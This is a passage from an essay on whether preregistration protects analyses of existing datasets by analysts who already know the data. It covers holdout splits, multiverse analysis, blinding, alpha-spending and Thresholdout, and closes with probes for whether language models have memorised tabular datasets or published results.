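Suppose the apple researcher had measured ten unrelated outcomes, including mood, sleep and memory, and that each had a respectable theory in the literature connecting it with vitamin C. If apples affect none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. Suppose she gets one, writes up that outcome and derives the hypothesis from the relevant theory. The theory is older than the data and the derivation is valid, but she chose the theory because of the result.

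Rubin accepts that flexible theorising can produce a hypothesis to explain any set of results, but argues that many such hypotheses will have rationales that visibly lack coherence or parsimony, and that readers will rate them lower. Readers may well notice a contrived rationale. They are less likely to detect what the apple researcher did, because a sound rationale for one outcome picked from ten looks the same as a sound rationale for the only outcome considered.

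Knowledge of the data can also affect the analyst's choice of method, even if the hypothesis is use-novel, meaning that it was formed without using the data. A theory of religion may predict that religious people volunteer more, but it doesn't specify which questionnaire items to average or how to define an outlier.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober help explain why it matters whether a hypothesis predicted the data or accommodated them. A hypothesis accommodates data if its author built it to fit them. Every sample contains patterns that would recur in new data and noise that would not, and an author who keeps adjusting a hypothesis to the sample risks fitting the noise, which is called overfitting. An author who predicted the data could not have done this, so successful prediction is a sign that the hypothesis isn't overfitted.

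Weak predictivism is the view in philosophy that prediction is valuable for what it reveals about how the author arrived at the hypothesis. Maziarz reports an argument by Choi (2024) that this view favours preregistered research, because its defenders value prediction mainly for keeping the data from shaping the theory. An informed analyst's registration can't assure readers that the data didn't shape her hypothesis. She needs other evidence of this, such as the hypothesis being so simple that she had nothing to adjust to fit the data.

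### Severe tests of hypotheses taken from the data

Mayo defends error rates but doesn't think a test requires novelty of either kind. In her account, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would very probably have fared worse if it were false. Selecting hypotheses after looking at the data usually makes tests less severe, because it increases the chance that a false hypothesis will pass. On her blog, Error Statistics, she gives several examples in which such selection doesn't reduce severity.

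In one example, the police search a DNA database for a match with a sample from a crime scene. The same comparison gives them both the hypothesis that a particular person left the sample and the evidence for it. Suppose the database contains a million innocent people and the chance of a false match with each person is 1 in 10 billion. The chance of any false match in the search is then about 1 in 10,000, so a match is strong evidence. If the chance of a false match with each person were 1 in 10,000, the search would match about 100 innocent people.

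Mayo says a dent in her 1976 Camaro first convinced her that evidence used to construct a hypothesis can also support it. She looked for a car whose tail fin fitted the dent exactly, and concluded that a car of that type had caused it. She had constructed the hypothesis entirely from the evidence, but only that type of fin could plausibly have left such a dent.

The same reasoning can support some informed analyses of survey data. The 700 variables in NHANES form 244,650 pairs. Suppose an analyst who knows the file well reports an association with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. Even if she had tested every pair, the probability of finding such a result by chance would be at most about 1 in 40,000. If she had tested each pair in 1,000 different ways, it would be at most about 1 in 40. Selecting the association from what she had already seen therefore can't plausibly explain so small a p-value, and her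 plan adds almost nothing to the evidence for the association.

Few disputed findings are that strong. In the 28 NHANES papers on depression described earlier, 15 of the associations failed a correction for just 28 tests. Even a tiny p-value only makes chance an unlikely explanation. Readers can't tell from it whether the analyst left out a control variable because she knew including it would make the association disappear.

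The psychologist Daniël Lakens justifies preregistration on the grounds that a plan lets other researchers see whether the analyst's decisions made the test less severe. He and his colleagues therefore restrict the term "preregistration" to plans "demonstrably created without access to the data that will be analyzed" (quoted in Maziarz). In slides for a talk, Lakens (2025) asks whether researchers should preregister secondary data analyses and answers, "I think not." He suggests that open lab notebooks, in which researchers keep a public record of their work, might be a more coherent way to be transparent.

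Taken literally, the definition allows secondary data if an archive can prove that the analyst never had access. It excludes the Wisconsin plan's fictional analysts, however detailed their declaration. Lakens has good reason to deny that their plan gives the same assurance as one written without access. The plan may still be worth registering, depending on what it still prevents.

### The choices that a plan still removes

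An informed analyst often knows only part of what would help her choose a favorable analysis. The Wisconsin researchers knew how agreeableness was related to one measure of prosociality, but not whether removing outliers or dropping a control variable would help their new hypothesis. Once an analyst registers such choices, she can't try the alternatives and keep the most favorable one without disclosing it.

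Maziarz notes that in a simulation by Simmons and colleagues, freedom over five aspects of a study raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%. In the earlier table, an analyst who registered a second test after seeing a related one succeed had a false-positive rate of 14% at a correlation of 0.3, and 24% at 0.5. The comparison is rough because the calculations describe different situations, but it suggests that an analyst with modest prior knowledge and a fixed plan can be more reliable than one with no prior knowledge and no plan.

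The analyst's test does not have the 5% error rate she would normally state. A reader who accepts it as confirmatory should treat the p-value as too small by an unknown amount. As the correlation approaches 1, fixing the remaining choices achieves less, because she already knows roughly how the test will come out.

An informed analyst can also make the choices that most favour the result she wants before she registers, which Maziarz calls pre-hacking. Researchers often know how their methods affect results. For example, ordinary least squares gives outliers more weight than least absolute deviations does, so a researcher who suspects that the effect is larger among the outliers can register least squares. A drug company may register a trial that admits only the patients most likely to benefit. Even a plan that specifies every detail won't prevent this, because the favourable choice is part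 of the plan.

Maziarz is mostly concerned with new experiments, where pre-hacking raises the false positive rate less. The researcher uses her general knowledge to choose a question likely to give a favorable result, but if the treatment does nothing for the chosen patients, a correctly designed test of new data will still give a false positive only 5% of the time. With existing data, she may also know about chance features of the sample, such as three extreme respondents who produce the association, and a plan based on that knowledge can make noise look like a real effect.

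Finally, a plan removes choices only if the analyst follows it. Rubin argues that if researchers can improve the analysis after seeing the sample, the procedure's error rate is unknown even if they registered a plan, because nobody knows how many such changes they would make over many repetitions. An informed analyst can partly address this problem by always reporting the planned test beside any revised one. Readers then know the result of the planned test, but they still have to allow for what she knew about the data when she wrote the plan.

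### What guidance and journals permit

Guidance differs most over analysts who already know the result. Van den Akker and colleagues rule out a confirmatory test only when the analyst has direct knowledge of the result. This rule follows the argument from error rates fairly closely, but it still allows a confirmatory test by an analyst who can infer the result almost perfectly.

PCI Registered Reports is stricter in that, besides refusing Level 0 studies, it warns that learning even the likely conclusions could make a study ineligible. It is more lenient with meta-analyses and systematic reviews, whose authors have often read much of the evidence. For these, it generally waives the countermeasures against bias that it usually requires at Levels 1 and 2.

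The journal Evidence-Based Toxicology uses a similar scale, which it calls preregistration categories. Authors propose a category in their cover letter, and the handling editor decides. The journal says systematic reviews are typically Category 0 or 1, because their authors know the literature and may have analysed part of it before. It asks authors who have seen relevant data to add controls, explain the limitation, or both. It also states that no category is necessarily better than another.

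EBT will also give in-principle acceptance to a complete Level 0 plan, but it won't call the resulting article a Registered Report. For that label, authors must not have run the planned analyses on any of the data. The journal says explicitly that it does not follow Lakens and colleagues' proposal to define preregistration by test severity.

Separating acceptance from the label makes sense because they protect against different things. Reviewers of a Level 0 plan can still improve the methods, and the journal commits to publishing before it receives the results. But the authors knew the results when they decided to submit, so if they submit only the studies that turned out well, early acceptance won't correct the bias in what the journal publishes.

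Baldwin and colleagues say it is "debatable" how far prior access to the data invalidates a preregistration. They expect a plan to still reduce questionable practices, because it commits researchers to one strategy. They also warn that registration may make claims seem more credible than they are. This is a danger if readers see only that a study was "preregistered", since the word applies both to a plan written before data collection and to one written after years of working with the data. For stronger protection, they recommend reporting the results of every defensible analysis.

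### Hard cases

Suppose a researcher once read that religious people in the Wisconsin data volunteer for more hours. Ten years later she has forgotten the paper, and the same idea seems to her to follow obviously from theory. She can truthfully certify that she doesn't know the result. But she might never have found the idea promising if the paper had reported no association, so her choice may still depend on the data. Use-novelty doesn't settle the matter either. Her derivation may be sound without the forgotten result, but neither she nor her readers can tell why she chose that theory over another.

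Van den Akker and colleagues recommend reviewing earlier work, but if the analyst finds the paper that way, she acquires direct knowledge and, by their rule, has to abandon the confirmatory test. A colleague outside the project could instead search her old notes and reading lists and tell her only whether she had seen the result before. If she had, she should test the hypothesis on other data, because a result she has forgotten could still have influenced her choice of hypothesis, even though her declaration was honest.

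A hypothesis published before the data existed looks much safer. Rubin's example is a 2016 paper proposing that men tend to have higher self-esteem than women. Any researcher with later data on gender and self-esteem can test this hypothesis, and she can't have derived it from her own results. Rubin acknowledges that it is post hoc for her if she retrieves it only after seeing those results, but he thinks the important fact is that it was available to everyone else beforehand.

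The publication date shows that the data did not shape the hypothesis, but the analyst may still have chosen it because the data support it. If the literature contains 20 independent hypotheses about a dataset, all of them false, and the analyst picks whichever one the data support, the false-positive rate is 64% again. The data could also influence her choice of a self-esteem measure and an age range. Her case is strongest if the earlier paper also specified the method, and if she tests every hypothesis in that paper or has an independent reason for testing only one. Readers can at least count the published alternatives, which they can't do with an analyst's private hunches.

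In the last case, one of four authors has already run the analysis and the other three know nothing about it. PCI Registered Reports defines its levels by what "the authors" have done, so presumably one informed author makes the whole study ineligible. Even if the other three write the plan, the informed author can affect the result without revealing what she found. If they propose a series of plans and she encourages only those she knows will give a significant result, every plan they register will give one, even though they don't know her findings.

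When one author already knows the result, her three colleagues could defend a confirmatory claim if they chose the question, wrote the plan and decided to register it without her, and if they would have gone ahead whatever she thought of it. The separate entries that van den Akker and colleagues require for each author would disclose that she knew the result, but readers would also need to know who suggested the dataset. If she did, her colleagues may have started with a question that she already knew would give a significant answer.

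## Safeguards for analysts who have already seen the data

An analyst cannot unlearn a result, but she can test her hypothesis on data that played no part in suggesting it, or leave some of the analytic choices to people who know less about the data than she does. If she can do neither, she can require stronger evidence before claiming an effect. PCI Registered Reports usually expects authors to adopt a safeguard of this kind at its Levels 1 and 2.

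### Holding part of the data back

One way to obtain unseen data is to split the dataset at random. The analyst explores one part freely, registers the resulting hypotheses and methods, and tests them on the other part, the holdout sample. Baldwin and colleagues suggest exploring a moderate share of the data, such as 35%, while Bishop (2016), in *Open research practices*, suggests half. Baldwin and colleagues also suggest that an independent data manager should make the split, since an analyst who makes it herself has to handle the whole file.

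The holdout then serves as the fresh sample. An association that appeared by luck in the exploration part has only a 5% chance of being significant in the holdout, however many analyses the analyst tried first.

Splitting the data reduces power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. A one-sided test at the 5% level that would have 80% power on the full dataset has 64% power on the remaining 65% of the data and 55% on half the data, so splitting suits large surveys better than small ones. Running the registered test on the whole dataset to recover the lost power brings back the overlap in Mertens and Krypotos's example. If the analyst registered the test because it had succeeded in the 35% she explored, her false-positive rate on the whole dataset is about 30%.

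A random split also gives both parts the same faults. Suppose religious graduates who volunteer were unusually willing to return the Wisconsin questionnaire. Both parts would contain too many of them, so an association created by who responded would also appear in the holdout. Baldwin and colleagues therefore recommend replication in an independent sample even after a successful holdout test.

For an informed analyst, when she splits the data matters more than any of this. Suppose she reads a paper reporting a significant association in the full dataset, then sets aside 65% of the data as a holdout. The published result already includes the holdout data, so the two test statistics correlate at about √0.65, or 0.81. By the earlier calculation for correlated tests, a false positive in the paper would also reach significance in her holdout about half the time. The split protects against bias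 from what she learns in the exploration part, but not from what she already knew about the full dataset.

That is a reason for the archive to split the data before releasing any of it. Thibault, Kovacs and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis*, propose the Explore and Confirm Analysis Workflow, in which researchers receive a subset of the data, use it to develop an analysis script, register the script, and only then gain access to the rest. The workflow can't help with a dataset that anyone has been able to download for years.

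### Running every defensible analysis

If the dataset is too small to split, or the analyst knows it too well, she can run a multiverse analysis instead of choosing a single analysis. This means running every analysis that a reasonable researcher could defend and reporting all the results.

In a specification-curve analysis, the analyst lists the specifications, which are the possible combinations of choices about variables, exclusions, controls and models. She runs all of them and plots the effect sizes against the choices that produced them. She then tests the whole set jointly, because overlapping analyses of the same people are not separate pieces of evidence. To do this, she can shuffle the exposure among the participants many times, rerun every specification each time, and count how often the shuffled data give at least as many significant results as the real data.

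For the Wisconsin plan, the list might include the three measures of volunteering, each with and without outliers, with and without a control for number of siblings, and with and without a control for agreeableness, for a total of 24 specifications. Real lists often contain hundreds or thousands, which can be impractical when each model takes a long time to fit.

Baldwin and colleagues describe an application of specification curve analysis to digital technology and adolescent well-being. Researchers using large public surveys had reached conflicting conclusions about how the two are related. Orben and Przybylski (2019) found a negative association that explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The association was even smaller in specifications with adequate control variables and in those that allowed for errors in adolescents' recall of their technology use. An analyst who knew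 this could have made the association look larger or smaller through her choice of controls. Readers can see from the full specification curve how much the association depends on that choice.

In the Many-Analysts Religion Project, 120 teams analysed the same new data on 10,535 people in 24 countries. *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, the organisers' post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, reports the results for two questions. The first was whether religious people report higher well-being. All 99 answers that the organisers could put on a common scale showed a positive association with an interval that excluded zero, although hardly any two teams obtained the same estimate. (Three of the remaining 21 teams reported evidence against the association.) The second question was whether the association depends on how normal religion is in a country,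 and only 66 of 101 intervals excluded zero. An analyst who knew the data could therefore have gained little by choosing her method for the first question, but for the second she could have reported either a clear effect or no clear effect and defended her analysis.

Van den Akker and colleagues point out that an analyst can cherry-pick the list of analyses in a multiverse as easily as a single analysis. Suppose the Wisconsin authors suspected that controlling for agreeableness would remove their association. They could leave that control out and report 12 specifications, all positive, and the result would look more robust than if they had reported only one. Van den Akker and colleagues recommend preregistering the list, but that doesn't help if knowledge of the results shaped it. It would be better to have a colleague who doesn't know the results draw up the list, or to justify the control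 variables with a causal diagram that critics can dispute.

A longer list of specifications isn't necessarily safer. Specification curves usually give every analysis equal weight, so a dozen poor models can outweigh two good ones. No list can correct for a chance pattern in the sample, either. If religious people happen to volunteer more in this sample, the association is likely to appear in most of the 24 specifications, because they all use the same people. A multiverse reduces the advantage of knowing which method gives the wanted result, but not the advantage of knowing that the association is there.

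### Masked data and blinded analysts

Analysts change many of their plans for innocent reasons. The analyst opens the file, finds that a variable is mostly missing or badly skewed, and has seen the result by the time she finds a remedy. Physicists have long avoided this problem by developing their analyses on altered data, and some psychologists now do the same.

Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, divide the work between a data manager and an analyst. The data manager shuffles the outcome values among the participants, which destroys any association between the outcome and the other variables. The analyst develops the whole analysis on the shuffled file, registers it, and then receives the real data. Shuffling keeps every value, so she can still inspect the outcome's distribution and look for outliers. If the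 outcome consists of several questionnaire items, the data manager keeps each person's answers together so that the analyst can check whether the items agree with one another.

Baldwin and colleagues describe two variants. In the first, the data manager scrambles all the variables, which keeps the analyst from detecting predictors so closely related that a regression cannot separate their effects. In the second, the manager withholds only the outcome, so the analyst can still check the predictors for this problem. Researchers who match exposed people with similar unexposed people often work this way, completing the match before they see any outcomes. However, an analyst can sometimes infer the result from the predictors. For example, if she knows that poor sleep strongly predicts depression and sees that people with low vitamin D sleep badly, she can guess how vitamin D and depression are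 related.

The religion project also compared blinding with ordinary preregistration. Of its 120 teams, 61 preregistered their analyses without seeing the data, and 59 planned them on a blinded version. The estimated probability that a team would depart from its plan was 38% with preregistration and 20% with blinding. The difference was clearest for choices that depend on what the data look like. Ten of the eleven teams that changed their rules for excluding participants had preregistered, as had eight of the nine that changed how they measured religiosity. Both methods took about the same amount of work.

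This is good evidence that people plan better when they can see the shape of the data. It is weaker evidence about bias, because the teams reported their own deviations and the comparison doesn't show whether any deviation favoured a particular result. The dataset was also new to the teams, so the experiment couldn't show whether blinding restrains analysts who already know what the data contain.

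Blinding can also keep an analysis confirmatory when the analyst departs from the preregistered plan. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* concerns the finding that people's slowest responses are the most closely related to their intelligence. After the researchers preregistered a plan, one of them prepared the analysis on blinded data, found an inconsistency in the plan and departed from it slightly. The researchers still call the analysis confirmatory, which seems right, since he could not have known which version would favour the hypothesis. After he received the real data, they found and corrected a coding error that had mislabelled some of the stimuli. They consider this change harmless too, because the correction was unambiguous. But Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen warn of "biased debugging", the tendency to search harder for errors when a result is unwelcome.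 Even when a correction is obvious, researchers might not have looked for the error if they had liked the result.

Masking a dataset does not make an analyst forget what she has already seen in it, and if the data are public she can download the original file. An author who has seen the data can instead recruit an analyst who has never seen them. PCI Registered Reports accepts a fairly general analysis plan from authors who do this, provided that the blinding is robust and they describe it in enough detail for others to reproduce. The blinded analyst then decides how to handle outliers and missing answers without knowing which choices favor the hypothesis. The author has still chosen the question, however, and if she also tells the analyst which control variables to use, she passes on her knowledge of the data.

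### Stricter significance thresholds

Lowering the threshold doesn't require changing who does the work or what they see. How low it must be depends on what the analyst knew, and in one simple case a safe value can be calculated.

Suppose an analyst sees that one test is significant at the 5% level and therefore registers a related test, with threshold α. If both null hypotheses are true, the first test had a 5% chance of being significant. The probability that both tests are significant is at most α, because that requires the second to be significant. Given the first result, the second test's false-positive rate is therefore at most α/0.05. Setting α = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 keeps this rate at or below 5%, however strongly the tests are correlated. That threshold is far stricter than necessary for weakly related tests. At a correlation of 0.5, a threshold of about 0.006 would be enough.

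The stricter test misses more real effects. If a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect an effect 80% of the time, the same test at the 0.0025 level would detect it only 37% of the time. To restore 80% power, the analyst would need a sample about 2.2 times as large, but she usually can't add participants to existing data.

The calculation also assumes that she saw only one result and learned only that it was significant. If she knows that the planned test will give a p-value of 0.0001, she also knows that it will pass a threshold of 0.0025. If she has looked at many results, the threshold has to account for all of them, and after years of work with a dataset neither she nor an editor can count them.

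A p-value threshold does not address bias either. If an analyst has left out a control variable that she knows would remove an association, the p-value will keep getting smaller as the sample grows, so the association will pass any threshold in a large enough survey.

### Plans written before the answer exists

New data avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody can know chance features of a sample that does not exist yet. But a new survey wave isn't always an independent sample. Unlike NHANES, a cohort study measures the same people repeatedly, so a chance difference between them can persist. Suppose boys in a cohort happened to be significantly happier than girls in the first wave, although the population has no such difference. If individual well-being correlates at 0.6 between the waves, the test statistics for the two waves will also correlate at about 0.6, and the chance difference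 will be significant again about 31% of the time. A new wave of the same cohort gives better protection when the outcome is a new event since the last wave, such as a first diagnosis of depression.

Economists used official statistics in this way before preregistration was common in their field. They had long disagreed about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and David Neumark was a prominent advocate of the view that it does. The United States raised its federal minimum from $4.25 to $4.75 an hour in October 1996 and to $5.15 in September 1997. Neumark wrote a detailed plan and submitted it to the journal *Industrial Relations* before the government released the employment data he would use. In *The Employment Effects of Minimum Wages* (2001), he cautioned that the limited data might not yield many significant effects, but judged the evidence most consistent with job losses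 among younger, less-skilled workers.

Neumark knew the earlier data as well as anyone, and that knowledge doubtless influenced which workers he chose to study. But he could not have learned from it how employment would fluctuate in months for which no figures were available. His plan left more freedom in interpreting the results, since a critic could have read the same mixture of mostly weak results as showing no clear effect. To prevent this, Baldwin and colleagues recommend that analysts state in advance how they will interpret each possible result.

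In a later example, Patorno and colleagues used existing data to try to predict the result of CAROLINA, a randomised trial comparing the cardiovascular safety of two diabetes drugs, linagliptin and glimepiride, while it was still running. In *Using Real-World Data to Predict Findings of an Ongoing Phase IV Cardiovascular Outcome Trial* (2019), they used American insurance claims from 2011 to 2015 to match 24,131 pairs of patients who had started one drug or the other. Before analysing the main outcome, they checked that the groups were similar and that the data reproduced a known effect, the higher risk of low blood sugar with glimepiride. They also registered their protocol.

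They estimated a hazard ratio of 0.91, meaning that patients on linagliptin had cardiovascular events at 0.91 times the rate of patients on glimepiride, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.05. The trial later gave 0.98, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.14. Both intervals had upper limits below 1.3, the trial's criterion for calling linagliptin no worse than glimepiride.

The claims data were several years old when the researchers registered their protocol, so readers have to trust that the researchers had not already examined the main outcome. But they could not have adjusted the analysis to match the trial, because the trial's result wasn't known. The trial's investigators also assigned the drugs at random, so the trial would probably have exposed a claims result that came from differences between the patients who received each drug. No holdout from the claims data could have done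 that. One success doesn't prove that such predictions are reliable, especially when the correct answer was that the drugs hardly differed. A series of predictions, with the failures published too, would be much more persuasive.

### When many teams use the same data

These safeguards all apply to a single team. If many teams analyze the same dataset, it could keep producing false positives even if every team follows them. Thompson and colleagues simulated 100 successive tests on data with no real associations. Without correction, at least one test was almost always significant. They compared three ways of adjusting the significance threshold as tests accumulate.

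Under α-debt, the threshold for each new test is 0.05 divided by the number of tests so far. Under α-spending, the thresholds for all tests must add up to no more than 0.05, and in one version each test uses half of what remains.

| Test number | Threshold under α-debt | Threshold under α-spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | effectively zero |

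α-spending keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it soon makes the dataset useless for new questions. α-debt leaves later researchers a realistic chance of finding something, at the cost of a growing error rate. After 100 tests its thresholds add up to about 0.26, which is the upper limit on the chance of at least one false positive. The third procedure, α-investing, gives later researchers a larger allowance after each significant result and a smaller one after each failure. It controls the expected proportion of false discoveries among all discoveries.

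With all three methods, researchers who test real effects late in the sequence are more likely to miss them, so poor questions asked by earlier teams can hurt later ones. Prior knowledge also creates a problem for α-investing, because an analyst who already knows that an association is in the data can register it, gain the extra α awarded for a significant result, and use that to test a more doubtful hypothesis.

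The procedures also need someone to count the tests, including unpublished ones. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a dataset cannot fully combine open access, a stable false-positive rate, and no statistical penalty for the researchers who share it.

It is uncertain how much damage repeated use has done. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* suggests that researchers trying to beat published results on a familiar dataset may choose features they know will work on it, but acknowledges that its own data don't directly show this. In machine learning, where thousands of people may tune their models on one dataset, *OpenML* reports no documented case of overfitting caused by reuse, but says it could happen.

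Dwork and colleagues offered a technical solution in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). An ordinary holdout can be relied on for only one round of testing, because each result reveals something about the held-out data that can influence the next analysis. With their reusable holdout, analysts have full access to a separate training set but can query the holdout only through an algorithm, Thresholdout, which limits what each answer reveals. They ask for averages, such as the proportion of people for whom a prediction is correct.

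For each question the analyst asks, Thresholdout compares the average in the training set with the average in the holdout. If they differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, she receives the training-set average and learns little except that it holds up. If they differ by more, her finding was probably peculiar to the training set. She then receives the holdout average with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

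The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the answers. For a holdout of n people, a budget B and a noise rate σ, Thresholdout's privacy parameter is 2B/(σn) (smaller is better). With 10,000 people, a budget of 10 and a noise rate of 0.01, the parameter is 0.2, so replacing one person's record could change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. Because the analyst learns so little about any individual, she can't easily fit her hypotheses to chance features of the holdout.

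Correct guesses don't count against the budget, so researchers can ask many more questions than it would otherwise allow. But according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size. The paper proposes an alternative that answers only yes or no and accepts a wider range of hypotheses. Researchers would explore one part of the data by any method, then use the generic holdout to confirm their findings before publication.

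Either system requires an archive that never releases the holdout data. It is too late to withhold data from the Wisconsin study or NHANES, since thousands of people already have the files. Even for a new survey, the guarantee covers only what analysts learn by querying the algorithm. It does not cover what a doctoral student learns from a published table based on the full sample, or what a language model learns from that table in training.

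## What a language model has seen, and how to find out

A human analyst who has to declare her prior knowledge can search her old papers and notes. A language model has no such record of its training, and the developers of leading models seldom publish the text they used. Researchers therefore use memory probes, which test what a model can recall or recognise of a dataset or result without first being given the material.

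### Rows, statistics, findings and lore

The agent planning an NHANES study of vitamin D and depression may have memorized rows of the dataset, meaning the values recorded for individual participants. Even if it can't reproduce a single row, it may have learned summary statistics, such as the correlation between vitamin D levels and depression scores. It may also have learned a published effect, such as the association on which earlier NHANES papers disagreed. Finally, it may have learned which methods usually give good results. On a public machine-learning benchmark, this includes which algorithm tends to perform best.

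Summary statistics and published effects are the most serious problem for a plan, because either can give an agent direct knowledge of the answer to the plan's question. Rows are less immediately useful, because the agent would have to write out many of them and calculate the association, although an agent that can run code could do this. Lore is mostly indirect knowledge, and much of it is harmless. If one algorithm usually beats another on tables of data, it will probably do so on new tables too. Lore about a particular dataset is more of a problem, for example if everyone who has worked on it has learned that one odd way of grouping ages improves the score.

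### Recall, recognition and influence

A model recalls training material if it can produce it unaided, and recognises the material if it can pick it out from alternatives or name its source. The material influences the model if it affects what the model does, whether or not the model can recall or recognise it.

The results in an agent's training text can spoil its plan only if the agent would have written a different plan had those results been different. An agent may leave food security out of its vitamin D model because most of the papers it was trained on did, yet be unable to give a single number from those papers, much like the researcher who has forgotten the paper that first made her hypothesis seem promising. Another agent may recite the published effect correctly and still write an unaffected plan, because the researchers in charge had already fixed every choice.

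Most probes test recall or recognition, because a researcher can check a recalled number against the paper. To measure how exposure influenced an agent's plan, she would have to know what the agent would have planned without it.

### Asking a model to complete a table

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) developed a set of probes for tabular data and tried them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now old, but later researchers still use the tests. The ten datasets included standard teaching and benchmark files that anyone can download, such as California Housing and Adult Income, from the American census. The two controls were Spaceship Titanic, which appeared after the models' training cut-off, and a hospital dataset on pneumonia that its owners had never put on the internet.

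A chat model asked to continue a table tends to describe it instead. Bordt and colleagues got round this by showing the model examples of the task from other datasets before naming the target dataset. The examples show the format without revealing anything about the target. Bordt and colleagues used this technique to have the models generate 1,000 rows for a dataset, then compared the correlations between the generated columns with those in the real file.

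Four further tests look for stored rows:

- In the header test, the model sees the first few rows of the file and has to continue with the next ones.
- In the row completion test, it sees several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to give the next row exactly.
- In the feature completion test, it sees one row with a nearly unique value removed, such as a name or a number with many decimal places, and has to supply that value.
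- In the first token test, it only has to produce the beginning of the next row. The researchers compare its accuracy with that of always giving the commonest beginning, or of a simple classifier.

GPT-4 passed every applicable test on the Iris, Wine, Titanic and OpenML Diabetes datasets, and failed them all on the two controls. On Adult Income and California Housing, both models could continue the first rows of the file but could not complete rows from the middle. Bordt and colleagues suggest this is because programmers often print the first few rows of a dataset in notebooks they post online.

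Yet the rows the models made up for California Housing had almost the same correlations as the real data. On average, GPT-3.5's invented rows shared 3.1 of 10 values with the closest real row, about as many as real rows share with one another. The model had apparently learned the statistical pattern of the dataset without storing most of its rows.

That result should worry the reader of a registration, even though it would reassure someone concerned about privacy. A registered test usually concerns an association, and the models could supply associations for a dataset whose rows they mostly could not reproduce. A probe that tests only whether a model can reproduce rows would have missed this. Some of these correlations are easy to guess, though, since anyone would expect houses to cost more in richer districts.

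A model's memory of the rows can also distort an analysis. Given 20 example passengers from the Titanic data, GPT-4 predicted who survived with 98% accuracy, compared with 84% for a standard algorithm fitted to the full training data. On Spaceship Titanic, a dataset the model could not have seen, GPT-4's accuracy was 69% and the algorithm's was 80%.

### Quizzes with altered copies of the data

Recognition is easier than recall for both people and models, so *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) replaces free completion with multiple-choice questions. In one kind, the model sees a real row with about a fifth of its columns hidden and chooses among five sets of values for the gaps. In the other, it sees five complete rows and picks the one that occurs in the dataset. The researchers favour unusual rows because a model is less likely to get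 them right from general patterns.

One test is to ask a model the same questions about four versions of each dataset. The first is the real file. The "like" version redraws every column independently, which keeps the typical values but destroys the relationships between columns. The "swapped" version exchanges each value for another according to a fixed rule, which preserves the relationships but changes the values. The "obfuscated" version replaces the names of columns and categories with codes. If a model does well on the real file and badly on the "like" version, it is using relationships within rows and not just typical values.

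The researchers then compare the model's answers with random guesses on the same questions. They look only at questions that just one of the two got right, and test whether the model got more of these right than chance would explain. If it did so on the real file, they count this as contamination, which means that the training data included material the model is later asked to work on.

They found contamination in four of eight public datasets: Adult Income, Titanic, Iris and a file on credit-card defaults. Five openly available models took both this quiz and the row completion test on Adult Income. None completed a row in 250 attempts, but all five beat chance on the quiz.

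But the quiz can miss exposure that the older test catches. On Iris, Mistral-7B completed 52 of 250 rows correctly and the quiz found nothing, while Qwen-14B completed one row and the quiz flagged the model. Anyone who wants to rule out exposure would have to run both tests, and even then, Silvestri and colleagues warn that their method can detect contamination but never prove there was none. They found no sign of the mushroom dataset, though it has been public for decades.

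The rule for declaring contamination is also easy to meet, because a model could beat random guessing on the Titanic questions by knowing that first-class tickets cost more than third-class ones. All the models did worse once the researchers had replaced the names with codes, but the codes keep a model from using general knowledge of ships as well as from recognizing the dataset, so the loss of either could explain the drop. The difference matters for an analysis plan because general knowledge about ticket prices would hold in any sample of passengers, whereas memory of these rows includes their chance features.

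### Searching the training text

Searching the training data directly would be better, and this is possible for a few models. Tabula-8B is a language model that its developers fine-tuned on about 4 million tables from the web and then tested on hundreds of datasets. They released the tables along with the model. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) searched those tables for the contents of ten of the test datasets, chosen from 165 because the model was most accurate on them.

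Eight of the ten datasets were contaminated. One of the eight covered 753 women and recorded the number of children, the husband's working hours and whether the woman was in the labour force. Tabula-8B predicted labour-force status correctly 99.6% of the time, but all 753 rows were in the training tables, answers included. A search for identical column names might have missed some of this overlap, because a column called "kids618" in the test file was "k618" in the training copy.

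In another case, the task was to predict the weekday of an exercise session from information that included its date. The training tables contained none of these sessions, but a search for one date together with its weekday found 844 matches in unrelated tables, including a record of transit delays in Toronto. The model could have learned the answers without seeing the dataset. Similarly, an agent that has learned from papers on earlier NHANES rounds may know some of the answers in a new round without having seen its data.

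Gorla and Puduppully also came closer than most to measuring how exposure influences a model's answers. They trained another copy of Tabula-8B's base model on general instructions, with no tables. For tasks that asked which quarter of the range a number fell in, they added 10,000 examples of that answer format. On these tasks, Tabula-8B beat the copy by 17.9 percentage points on 12 datasets of stock prices and similar figures, which are common on the web, but had no advantage on the other 14 datasets. This suggests that exposure to the data improved Tabula-8B's answers, although the two groups of datasets also differ in other ways.

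Even when a training set is open, searching it gives only partial assurance that the model hasn't seen a dataset. The collection was too large to search in full, so the search covered only selected datasets and patterns. It also covered only the tables used for fine-tuning, not the much larger body of text the base model had already learned from.

### Asking for a published effect

A research agent's knowledge of a dataset may come entirely from papers about it. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models*, checked for such knowledge as part of a larger project. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and text of 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science, and had it reanalyse one claim from each. The studies were published between 2009 and 2018, well before the model's training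 cut-off, so it might have remembered the results.

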